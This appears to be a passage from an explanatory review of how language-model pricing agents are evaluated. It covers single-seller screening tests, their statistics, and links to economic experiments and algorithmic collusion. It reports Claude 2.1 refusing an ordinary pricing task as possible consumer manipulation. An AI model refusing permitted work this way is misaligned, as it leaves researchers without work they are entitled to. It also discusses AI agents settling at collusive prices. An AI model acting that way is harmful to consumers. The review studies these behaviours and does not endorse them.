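|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary payments, rank shown | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Payment by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributed contributions by the 25.5 per cent who still contributed under payment by rank to confusion. He attributed the gap between that figure and 56.8 per cent to kindness, and left the remaining gap unclassified because showing people their rank could have reduced either kindness or confusion. On average over the ten rounds, confusion accounted for 33 per cent of decisions to contribute and kindness for 43 per cent, with 23 per cent unclassified. The share due to confusion fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last.

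The method misclassified one subject paid by rank as confused. He had played selfishly for five rounds, then gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance". Paying by rank also complicates the game, so it may have confused people.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) replaced the human partners with computers. Twenty people played in ordinary groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computer players. Together, the three computers contributed three quarters of the human groups' average total for the same round. In the first round, for example, the human groups had averaged 124 tokens, so the computers contributed 93. Before each decision, the experimenters told those 32 people how much the computers would contribute and reminded them that their own choice could not affect that amount.

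The computers' contributions changed from round to round on a preset schedule, so these subjects faced a drifting environment. In an earlier version of the experiment the computers contributed the same amount every time, and the results were very similar.

People contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when playing with other people and 28.6 per cent when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion explained 28.6 of the 52.8 percentage points, or 54 per cent of contributions, and that social motives explained the other 24.2 points.

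This subtraction assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions, and that nobody has a social reason to contribute when the partners are computers. Either assumption could be wrong. Knowing the computers' total in advance may have made the incentives clearer, in which case the comparison underestimates confusion in the human groups. If confusion in those groups accounted for 35 points, social motives would account for only 17.8.

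The subtraction can also err in the opposite direction, by counting contributions made for other reasons as confusion. Houser and Kurzban note that subjects might have contributed to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they didn't believe the instructions. Some people might also treat a computer as a social partner out of habit, even if they know it's a program.

*Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a more closely matched design. Each person in a human group has a "twin" who plays with computers and sees the same contributions from the other members in every round. The twin also gets a sealed envelope containing the computers' choices and can open it afterwards to confirm that they were fixed in advance. This design helps with disbelief and with differences in what people see, but not with social habits.

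Cotten and colleagues report experiments with computer partners in which the share of contributions due to confusion was estimated at 54 per cent in a single-round game and 52 per cent in a repeated one. Those figures are close to Houser and Kurzban's. However, Houser and Kurzban's subjects cut their contributions from 46 to 14 per cent of their tokens over ten rounds with computer partners, which suggests that confusion fades with experience. The repeated game that Cotten and colleagues describe showed no such decline.

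In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler (2010) found that confused people take cues from the game's parameters and from what other players do, rather than simply choosing at random. A person who contributes more when others do may therefore seem to be returning a kindness, but could be using the others' choices as a hint about which choices earn more. Lee's GPT-5 nano agents copied prices in much the same way. A computer partner exposes this kind of copying, because it shows the player no kindness to return.

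Economists still disagree about how far confusion explains contributions in public goods games. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* argues that it cannot account for the pattern of contributions. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* acknowledges the objection that a game with computerised partners may not be the same game as one with human partners.

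That objection is stronger for the pricing game. In the public-goods game, a selfish player should contribute nothing with either kind of partner, so any contribution is a departure from the same benchmark. In the pricing game, removing the competitor raises the best price from 1.47 to 1.80, so the difference between an agent's solo and duopoly prices would reflect both its mistakes and the change in the best price. An evaluator can instead measure how far the agent's profit falls short of the maximum in the solo market, but can't tell from that shortfall how many of the agent's mistakes would recur with a competitor.

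Errors are also easier to miss in pricing. Andreoni notes that a confused player in the public-goods game can only contribute too much, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in games where the best choice lies in the middle of the range. If a lone seller charges 1.60 in half its periods and 2.00 in the other half, its average price equals the best price, 1.80, but it earns about 50 a period instead of the 55.2 it would earn by always charging 1.80.

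The dispute also matters to researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that models can reproduce how groups of people behave. If part of that behaviour comes from confusion, a close match with people isn't evidence that a model understands the incentives.

### Overbidding without a seller

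Removing the other player can also show that a supposedly strategic mistake has little to do with other players. Bidders for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, often pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A bidder tends to win after overestimating the value, and many bidders fail to allow for this. One theory is that they don't think hard enough about what the other side knows.

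Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this with a game about buying a company. In the usual version, the seller knows what the company is worth, the buyer knows only that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the company becomes worth 50 per cent more once the buyer owns it. The seller accepts any bid at or above its current value.

If the buyer bids 60, the seller accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less, so its average value when the bid succeeds is 30. It is worth 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60 and loses 15. The same reasoning applies to any positive bid up to 100, so the best bid is zero. In earlier experiments, people typically bid between 50 and 75.

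Charness and Levin removed the seller from the game. Their subjects saw 100 cards face down on a screen, with values from 0 to 99, then made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the card's value. The instructions never mentioned a seller, and there was nobody whose knowledge or motives a subject could misjudge.

People still overbid in this version. Those who started with it and had brief instructions bid 38.9 on average and bid zero in only 7.5 per cent of periods. Fuller instructions and 30 periods of practice on a simpler version helped, but people given both still bid 29.1 on average and bid zero in only 40 per cent of periods.

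The simpler version had 50 cards worth 0 and 50 worth 99. The only sensible bids were 0, which risks nothing, and 99, which gives an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Most people worked out that bidding anything in between was pointless, but many still chose 99. Charness and Levin then presented the options to 86 other people as lotteries with the gains and losses stated, and about 80 per cent chose correctly. The main difficulty seems to have been working out what a successful bid would imply about the card, which was unnecessary in the lotteries.

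Taken literally, theories about misjudging other people cannot explain these mistakes. However, none of the conditions had a human seller, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse people would have done against one. The bids of 50 to 75 came from other studies with other subjects.

People may dislike bidding zero for 30 periods because it is boring, and when the best bid is zero, every error is an overbid. Charness and Levin therefore also ran sessions with card values from 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and earns a profit on average. A pricing test has the same advantage if its best price is well away from both the cost and the price ceiling.

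### GPT-4 against scripted opponents

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gave language models opponents that followed known rules. It tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all now several generations old. Each game had two players with two options each and lasted ten rounds. The prompt listed the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history so far, so unlike the pricing agents, the models didn't have to discover the payoffs themselves.

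The models first played 1,224 games against each other, covering six families of payoff tables. Akata and colleagues divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both sides had always played in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and 0.798 in the family that includes the coordination game described below. These scores partly depend on how favourably the opponent played, so they don't measure optimisation alone.

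The scripted opponents allow a cleaner comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. One script always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected only in the first round. None of them reacted to the model, so the best play against all three was to defect in every round. The last column below is calculated from the payoffs.

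| Opponent's script | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 of 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Always defects | 9 of 10 | 45 | 50 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 of 10 | 90 | 95 |

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving because it never cooperated again after a single defection, but playing this way scored almost as many points as possible. GPT-4 fell furthest short of the maximum against the opponent that always cooperated, where it missed out on 2 points per round.

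That shortfall doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't optimise, because it didn't know that its opponent would never retaliate. The same ten rounds of cooperation would have been close to ideal against tit-for-tat, where the best score, 82, comes from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. When the experimenters told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round and earned the maximum. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection.

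Researchers disagree about what counts as playing a game well. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues point out that some evaluations of language models in games reward rational play and others reward cooperation, and that these standards conflict in the prisoner's dilemma.

GPT-4's mistakes were harder to justify in a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. Two players choose between football and ballet and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match on football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7; if they match on ballet, the points are reversed. One scripted player alternated between football and ballet, the kind of turn-taking that people often settle into.

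GPT-4, whose payoffs favoured football, chose it in all ten rounds and matched its opponent in five, earning 50 points. Following the opponent's pattern would have earned 85. GPT-4 did the same when the experimenters changed the option labels, the currency and the story around the game. When they changed the payoffs to favour the other option, it chose that one every time.

GPT-4 had nevertheless recognised the pattern. When Akata and colleagues also asked it to predict the other player's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it read the game as an outside observer. But it didn't use its predictions to choose its own move, so a test of prediction alone would not have revealed the problem.

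Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate from the fifth round and matched the opponent's move in eight of ten rounds, which works out at 71 points. The reported rates against scripted opponents are all multiples of ten per cent, so each seems to come from a single ten-round game. The exact scores therefore deserve less weight than the pattern that recurred across the varied prompts.

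The change also helped against opponents who could respond. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played Battle of the Sexes with the predict-first version of GPT-4 coordinated more often and scored 0.74 points higher on average than those who played with the ordinary version. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first slightly increased joint cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

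## The single-agent pricing test, step by step

In late 2023, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer screened language models for their pricing duopoly by requiring each one to find the best price in a market with no competitor. Their later work in *EconEvals* turned this screening test into a score, and other researchers have used versions of the test to choose their own models.

### The monopoly experiment

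The candidates were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude Instant and Claude 2.1 from Anthropic, and Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. Each played three runs of 300 periods. One run used the ordinary currency scale, and the other two multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 and 10 respectively, so the solo prices were 1.80, 5.77 and 18.02.

Changing the scale of all prices and costs helps catch pricing rules that work at only one scale. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small model by having it play the duopoly against copies of itself. It learned to charge half a unit more than its cost, which is close to the Nash price at the ordinary scale. When they multiplied all amounts by ten, the model still added about half a unit to its cost of 10, although the Nash markup had grown to 4.7.

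The prompt in the monopoly experiment did not mention exploring different prices, although both of the prompts in the later duopoly did.

The agent can make many mistakes and still have enough periods to find the best price. Demand has no random element, so a single period at a given price shows exactly what that price earns. Profit rises steadily up to the best price and falls steadily beyond it. A textbook method called golden-section search tries prices inside a range and repeatedly discards the part that cannot contain the peak. Starting from a range of 1 to 4.50, it would need about eight trials to get within 5 per cent of the solo price. An agent that hasn't found the price after 200 periods had enough data to find it and used that data badly.

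Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer made three checks in order:

1. Did the model's replies follow the template, which asked for its thoughts, new text for its two files, and a price? If a reply didn't fit, the program repeated the query up to ten times. Ten failures in a row ended the run.
2. Did the price converge? They looked at the last 100 periods and required the 10th and 90th percentile prices to lie within 5 per cent of some single price.
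3. Was that single price the solo price?

| Model | Valid output | Converged | Converged to the solo price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Instant | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4 did better than the criterion required. From period 101 onwards, it earned at least 99 per cent of the best possible profit in 96 per cent of periods, which requires a price within about 3.5 per cent of the solo price. It was the only model that went on to the duopoly.

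The other four models all scored zero on the last check, but they failed in different ways. Claude Instant is the clearest case of poor optimisation, because it settled on a wrong price in every run. GPT-3.5 usually didn't settle on a price. Llama 2 produced so many malformed replies that none of its runs finished, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could set prices.

Two of Claude 2.1's runs ended, at periods 2 and 6, because it refused to do the task. In one refusal, it wrote that pricing recommendations could "potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". The model probably refused almost every time it read those particular prompts. If it had refused each query with a probability of one half, ten refusals in a row would occur in only about one period in a thousand. The refusals therefore reflect what Claude 2.1 was willing to do, and the only evidence of its ability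 is the one run it completed, in which it converged to the wrong price.

Newer models can also fail to give a price. In Tran and Yu's duopoly runs with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 9 per cent of replies under one prompt had no readable price, mostly because the model's reasoning had hit a length limit. Their program then kept the previous price. In a solo test, that rule would make prices steadier and the convergence check easier to pass, whereas the rule of ten retries could end the run. Two evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model because their software handles missing prices differently.

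### Notes between periods

After choosing GPT-4, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used the solo market to test how much the agent relied on its plans and insights files. They ran 12 monopoly runs in each of four versions:

| What the agent could read from the previous period | Runs that converged to the solo price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
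| Neither | 6 of 12 |

The agent wrote both files in every version, even when the program then erased them, so it always had the same amount of text in which to reason. It also saw the usual market record. Erasing the files removed its own conclusions, such as which prices it had already ruled out and what it meant to try next. The agent did almost as well with one file as with two, perhaps because it could record the same findings in either. If the notes made no difference, a gap as large as 12 successes against 6 would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Based on its 50 per cent success rate without the files, GPT-4 would have had a one in eight chance of passing all three runs if the experimenters had left them out from the start.

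Notes may matter less for models that reason at length before they answer. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used the same prompts without a file for plans, and found the file unnecessary for strong performance from open models based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But that finding comes from the two-firm game, and the prompts there included an initial round with prices within five cents of the Nash price, which left the agents less to search for and remember.

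### The *EconEvals* version

In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues turned the duopoly into a solo test by fixing the competitor's price at infinity and removing the competitor from the text the agent reads. Each model played three runs of 300 periods. A model's competency score is the share of its runs that converged to the solo price, under the same 5 per cent criterion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 passed all three runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none.

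The agents in this version use tools and have different instructions. The prompt tells them to explore all possible options thoroughly and warns that settling on a price that isn't the best would be costly. The duopoly agents get the same instructions, so this test resembles the duopoly experiment more closely than the 2023 test did. But the instructions also encourage agents to keep trying new prices, and agents that do so for too long score lower.

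It is unclear why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. It may have searched badly and settled far from the best price, settled just outside the permitted range, or found the best price and kept testing others. The 2023 results separated agents that never settled from agents that settled on the wrong price, but the *EconEvals* score combines them. A plot of the prices from the three runs would probably show what happened.

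### Other models

Researchers with small budgets have used the test to find a substitute for GPT-4. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried five cheaper or newer models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B. DeepSeek-V3 failed the monopoly test, but its successor V3.1 showed what Garra calls usable single-agent behaviour. Garra then used V3.1 for all the duopoly experiments, which cost about $100 in total.

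Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar checks on a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They separated two skills that the usual test combines, calculation and experimentation. To test calculation alone, they gave the model the demand function and asked for the best price, and 48 of 50 answers were within 5 per cent of the correct one. When they hid the demand function, so that the model had to experiment, it took until period 224 of a 300-period run to reach a stable price of 1.82, about 1 per cent above the solo price.

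The test gives stronger evidence of the model's skill at calculation than of its skill at finding the price by experiment. The results from fifty questions show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model calculates correctly at least 86 per cent of the time. A single long run shows that the model can find the price by experiment, but one run is too few to estimate how often it does so.

### What the 5 per cent criterion allows

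The criterion is stricter about price than it sounds, but more lenient about profit. The table gives the profit, calculated from the demand function, that a lone seller would earn by always charging the same price.

| Price | Distance from the solo price | Share of the best profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 20% below | 72% |
| 1.62 | 10% below | 92% |
| 1.71 | 5% below | 98% |
| 1.80 | none | 100% |
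| 1.89 | 5% above | 98% |
| 1.98 | 10% above | 92% |
| 2.16 | 20% above | 72% |

Profit barely changes near the best price. At the edges of the permitted band, the agent still earns 98 per cent of the maximum. An agent that settles at 1.90 is outside the band and fails, even though it earns only 2.4 per cent less than the maximum.

The percentiles allow roughly ten of the last 100 prices to be too high and another ten to be too low, so two agents with the same profit can get different results. Suppose two agents charge 1.80 in 82 of those periods and test other prices in the remaining 18. The first tests 1.98 every time, while the second tests 1.98 in nine periods and 1.62 in the other nine. Both earn 98.6 per cent of the best profit, but the second passes and the first fails, because more than a tenth of the first agent's prices are too high.

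An agent can also pass while earning much less. For example, it could charge the best price in about 80 periods, price at cost in half of the rest, and price too high to sell anything in the other half. It would earn nothing outside the 80 periods but still meet the criterion, with about 80 per cent of the best profit.

Once an agent has found the peak in this market, further testing is wasteful because demand never changes. But the agent doesn't know this. In *EconEvals* it can look up the current period number, but its instructions don't include how many periods remain or which ones count. Occasionally testing another price is a reasonable precaution for a seller that expects to be in business for a long time and thinks its customers might change.

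Whether a run passes also depends on when the price settles. In Keppo and colleagues' test, the model settled at period 224, 23 periods after the scoring window would have opened. Under the criterion used by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, the run would fail if the price was too high in more than about ten of those 23 periods, or too low in more than about ten. It would pass if most of those prices were already close to 1.80. If the window covered only the last 50 periods, the run would pass either way, provided that the price stayed where it was.

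It makes sense to judge prices as well as profits, because the duopoly's main result is a price and the Nash and joint-profit prices are only 0.45 apart. An agent that habitually prices 10 per cent too high when alone might raise its duopoly price by about a third of that gap if it made the same error there. An evaluator could easily mistake the increase for mild collusion.

### How much three runs can establish

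A model that passes each run with probability $p$ passes all three independent runs with probability $p^3$. If $p$ is 0.29, this is about 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95 per cent interval. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true pass rate from 29 to 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, a score of zero is compatible with any rate up to 71 per cent, and two passes out of three with any rate from 9 to 99 per cent.

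These intervals treat the three runs as repetitions of one experiment. In the 2023 test, each run had a different currency scale, so a model might succeed reliably at one scale and fail reliably at another. Tran and Yu found that currency scale had large effects in the duopoly. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, priced almost at the joint-profit level at the ordinary scale, but only about a quarter of the way from the Nash price to that level when they multiplied all amounts by ten.

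Three runs per model are too few to rank two models. If two models are equally good and three of their six runs pass, there is a one in ten chance that all three passes come from the same model. The contrast between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is as large as the test can produce, but by itself it would not reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other models strengthens the case against it. The seven models failed four of their 21 runs, including all three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the four failures had fallen on runs at random, the chance of some model failing all three of its runs would have been only about 2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did have trouble with this set-up, though its true pass rate could be well above zero.

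Testing several candidates and choosing the best makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an evaluator tries five models that each succeed in half their runs. There is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will pass all three runs, and the evaluator would then take an unreliable model into the duopoly. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-4, because after its selection it also passed all 12 runs with its files intact. Passing 15 runs out of 15 puts its pass rate at 78 per cent or more, at the same level of confidence.

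Errors are also more likely to affect a duopoly than a solo run, because either agent can fail. If a model finds the solo price half the time, and the two agents succeed or fail independently, three quarters of duopolies will include at least one agent that would have failed on its own. Three successes in three solo runs don't rule out a success rate that low.

More runs would help, and the solo test requires far fewer decisions than the experiments that depend on it. In *EconEvals*, the solo test took 900 pricing decisions for most models, while their 21 duopoly runs took 12,600 across the two agents. To show with the same confidence that a model passes at least 90 per cent of the time, an evaluator would need 36 solo runs without a failure, or 10,800 decisions. That would nearly double the number of decisions in the whole experiment, but a dozen runs without a failure would already raise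 the lower limit on the pass rate from 29 to 74 per cent.

### Scoring by profit

A test can also measure how much of the best possible profit an agent earns. *EconEvals*, by Fish and colleagues, does this in a separate pricing benchmark where customers' price sensitivity changes over time. An agent's score is its total profit in the last 50 of 100 periods, divided by the profit that perfect pricing would have produced. The easiest level has one product, like the solo test. Each model's score is an average over 12 markets.

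| Model | Solo runs passed | Share of best profit in the one-product benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 of 3 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 3 | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 of 3 | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 3 | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 3 | 76.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 of 3 | 68.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within about one point of GPT-5 on this benchmark and beat three models that had perfect scores in the solo test. The benchmark rewards agents for continuing to adjust their prices, while the solo test rewards them for stopping. Still, a model that could not search for a profitable price would be unlikely to score this well on the benchmark. The result fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the solo test because it kept changing its price.

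A profit score uses more of the data than a pass or fail. An agent that earns 97 per cent of the maximum profit and one that earns 40 per cent both fail the convergence criterion, so scores of 97, 96 and 98 per cent from three runs are much more informative than three fails.

Its weakness is that an agent can do well without learning anything. In the solo market, a seller that charges twice its cost sets a price of 2.00, sells 50 units and earns 91 per cent of the best profit. This rule works at every currency scale because the cost changes along with the other amounts. A price of 1.60 earns 90 per cent. An evaluator who set the pass mark at 90 per cent would accept any fixed price from 1.60 to 2.00, a range almost as wide as the gap between the Nash and joint-profit prices. The convergence criterion rejects the seller that charges twice its cost because its price is 11 per cent too high.

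One remedy is to compare agents with such simple rules as well as with the optimum. If setting the price at twice the cost earns 91 per cent of the optimal profit, an agent that earns 95 per cent has captured less than half of the profit that learning could add. Another remedy is to change the market so that common rules of thumb do badly, for instance by raising the cost relative to what customers will pay.

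Tran and Yu used a variant of the test in which a competitor's price is frozen at the joint-profit level of 1.92, and they reported both prices and profits. They preferred this to a monopoly because it is the same game they went on to study. The agent again has to learn demand from its own price history, and its best price is 1.66. On average, gpt-oss-20b ended at that price and earned 100 per cent of the best profit. Qwen3-32B missed it by about 0.42 on average and earned 68 per cent.

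Many of Qwen3-32B's runs matched the competitor's price. Copying explains only part of the shortfall, because an agent that always charged 1.92 would miss the best price by 0.26 and still earn 82 per cent of the best profit, so some runs must have done considerably worse than that.

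## What removing the competitor from the text changes

Tran and Yu froze the competitor's price but left the competitor in the text that the agent reads. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues removed the competitor from both the market and the text. This changes only a few lines, but the text is a language model's only source of information about its situation, so the change could affect its prices in more than one way.

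### What the test deletes

The agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are the same in the duopoly and the solo test and don't mention a competitor. The short messages used to start the agent using its tools, and to keep it using them, don't mention one either.

The text mentions the competitor in only two places. The description of the tool that returns past data includes the sentence "Additionally returns previous competitor prices set" (twice, apparently by mistake), and the data list the competitor's price in each period. For the solo test, Fish and colleagues deleted both, so the agent gets four numbers per period (its own price, sales, profit and unit cost) instead of five.

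In the 2023 test, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer also changed the opening instructions between the monopoly and the duopoly. If a model priced well in the monopoly and badly in the duopoly, the new instructions could have been part of the reason.

Neither test states that the seller has no competitors. A model may assume that, like most shops, it has some, and so price cautiously. It can still find the best price from its own records, because its sales depend only on what it charges.

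### Information and cues

Deleting the competitor from the text removes information that an agent could use. Suppose the competitor alternates between prices of 1.47 and 1.92. An agent that spots the pattern can alternate between the best responses, 1.47 and 1.66, and earn an average of 31.6 a period. The best single price earns an average of 30.7, so using the competitor's prices can raise profit by about 3 per cent in this market.

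An agent could recover some of this information without seeing the competitor's prices. If it held its own price at 1.59, its sales would jump between about 36 and 69 units. It might not realise that another seller was the cause, but it could learn the pattern and respond to it.

The deletion also removes a cue about what kind of situation the agent is in. Language models learn from a lot of text about price wars, undercutting and cartels, so the word "competitor" may lead the agent to reason about them even if the competitor's prices contain no useful information.

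An evaluator could test the cue and the information separately. To give only the cue, the text could mention another seller but withhold its prices. To give only the information, the data could include the competitor's prices under a neutral heading such as "Series B". A capable model might guess what Series B was, so the neutral heading would weaken the cue but might not remove it.

A simpler design varies whether the market contains a competitor and whether the text mentions one:

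| | Text mentions a competitor | Text doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor in the market** | The duopoly: a mixture of optimisation, expectations about the competitor and reactions to it | How an agent prices if another seller affects its sales without its knowledge |
| **No competitor in the market** | Whether the mention of a competitor draws the agent away from a known best price | The standard solo test: search and calculation |

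The standard solo test and the duopoly differ both in whether a competitor is present and in whether the text mentions one. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.79 in the duopoly, almost exactly the solo price of 1.80. If it also charged 1.80 when alone, it might be pricing in the duopoly as if it had no competitor. Alternatively, the competitor's presence might push its price down to 1.47, while reading about the competitor pushes it back up by 0.32. A duopoly without any mention of the competitor would distinguish these explanations, because the price would be about 1.79 under the first and 1.47 under the second.

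If a model passes the solo test and then prices strangely in the duopoly, the evaluator cannot tell whether the market or the text caused the strange pricing. This doesn't matter much if the evaluator only wants to screen out models that cannot find a best price.

To test the effect of the text alone, an evaluator could fix a competitor's price at the ceiling of 4.51. The competitor would then sell about one unit every 700 periods, so the agent's best price would still be 1.80. The text could describe the competitor truthfully and list its price every period.

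Among the language-model experiments, Tran and Yu's test with a competitor whose price was fixed at 1.92 comes closest to this. Qwen3-32B couldn't have copied the competitor's price without seeing it. But the competitor also took customers, so its presence changed the pricing problem as well as the text.

It would be just as easy to set up a duopoly that doesn't mention the competitor, by keeping both agents in the market and deleting the tool sentence and the block of competitor prices. The agents in the language-model markets of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and of Lee could always see their competitors' prices. The best evidence on sellers that don't take competitors into account comes from simpler algorithms.

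### Sellers that ignore their competitors

Firms often set prices with models that relate their sales only to their own price. Some researchers in revenue management, the study of how firms should price, conjectured that this is harmless. Because the data come from a competitive market, the estimates might reflect competition even though the models leave it out. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) examined this conjecture in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* for two sellers that repeatedly estimate demand from their own past prices and sales.

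They found that the conjecture holds only in some cases. Prices can converge to the Nash price or to the joint-profit price, depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand. Prices can also settle at many other levels, depending on where they started. Sellers that ignore competition can therefore earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

A short calculation shows how the same mistake can produce different prices. Suppose a seller that charges $p$ while its competitor charges $r$ sells

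$$d=\alpha-\beta p+\gamma r$$

units, at no cost. The seller ignores $r$ and fits a line $A-Bp$ to its own data. If the competitor's price tends to be $\rho$ higher when the seller's own price is one unit higher, a price rise appears to lose only $B=\beta-\rho\gamma$ customers, because the competitor's rise sends some of them back.

The most profitable price on the fitted line is $A/2B$, at which the seller expects to sell $A-Bp=Bp$ units. If both sellers settle at the same price $p$, each actually sells $\alpha-(\beta-\gamma)p$. Prices stop changing when the two quantities are equal:

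$$Bp=\alpha-(\beta-\gamma)p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta-\gamma-\rho\gamma}$$

If the two prices vary independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the formula gives the Nash price. The conjecture is right in this case, because the fitted line absorbs the competitor's average price into $A$. If the prices always move together, $\rho$ is 1 and the formula gives the joint-profit price. *Bandits and Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2018) sets out these two extremes. With $\alpha=0.48$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the price is 0.40 when $\rho$ is 0, about 0.53 when $\rho$ is one half, and 0.80 when $\rho$ is 1.

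The formula takes $\rho$ as given, but in a real market it depends on how the sellers experiment. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated this with the same demand values. Each seller ran a refined version of UCB1, the bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to rarely tried actions. The algorithm chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 and received only its own seller's profit, with random noise added, so it treated the effect of the competitor's price as more noise.

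Hansen and colleagues ran the simulations for 2 million periods and examined the last 1,000. Prices ended up near the Nash price of 0.40 when noise was large compared with the differences in profit, and near the joint-profit price of 0.80 when noise was small. A single firm that used the algorithm to set one price for both products reached 0.80 at every noise level, so the algorithm could find the best price when nobody else was making decisions.

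Low noise leads to high prices because two copies of the same program get similar results and tend to try the same price next. In the low-noise simulations, the two sellers' final prices were within one cent of each other 69 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in the high-noise ones.

In the pricing duopoly used throughout the earlier sections, which price looks better to a seller depends on how its competitor chooses. Suppose each seller can charge only 1.47 or 1.92. If the two always charge the same price, each earns a profit of 22.3 at 1.47 and 33.75 at 1.92, and concludes that the high price is better. If the competitor chooses by tossing a coin, the seller averages 29.5 at 1.47 and 22.8 at 1.92, and concludes that the low price is better.

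Hansen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how the sellers experimented. When both sellers used a method that picks a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise charges the most profitable price so far, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used the bandit algorithm and the other copied its price in real time, prices reached the joint-profit level regardless of noise.

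These results concern a very long run. If a period lasts 15 minutes, as Hansen and colleagues suggest it could, 2 million periods would take 57 years. In other simulations, most of the common bandit algorithms settled at competitive prices, and prices settled higher only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms. However, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which models sellers that may not know anyone else is involved, reports that a little randomness or asymmetry, for instance in how the algorithm breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent persistent high prices.

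Hansen and colleagues point out that a bandit algorithm behaves the same whether the competitor's prices are hidden or merely left out of its calculations. A language model, however, can react to the mention of a competitor without using the competitor's prices. The bandit results therefore show that high prices can arise without any mention of a competitor, but not what effect mentioning one would have on a language model.

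It is also unclear how far the simulation results carry over to language models. The duopoly in *EconEvals* has no random noise, the condition that produced high prices in the simulations. But language models generate words partly at random, so two copies of a model may not stay as closely synchronised as two copies of UCB1.

### Wording alone can move prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 two duopoly prompts that differed only in their opening instructions. The "profit opening" repeated that profit was important. The "undercutting opening" said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. It also suggested risky or aggressive experiments, and advised the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that it was the most profitable.

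Prices were higher with the profit opening than with the undercutting opening, where the average was 1.69. With 21 runs for each opening, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. Only the undercutting opening mentions a competitor, so in this experiment mentioning one coincided with lower prices. Prices may depend more on what the text says about a competitor than on whether it mentions one.

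Both agents in a market had the same opening, so part of the price gap could have come from the competitor. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer therefore ran 21 markets in which the two agents had different openings. The agent with the profit opening still charged more than its competitor, but less than it did against another agent with the profit opening, so its price depended on the competitor's behaviour as well as its own instructions.

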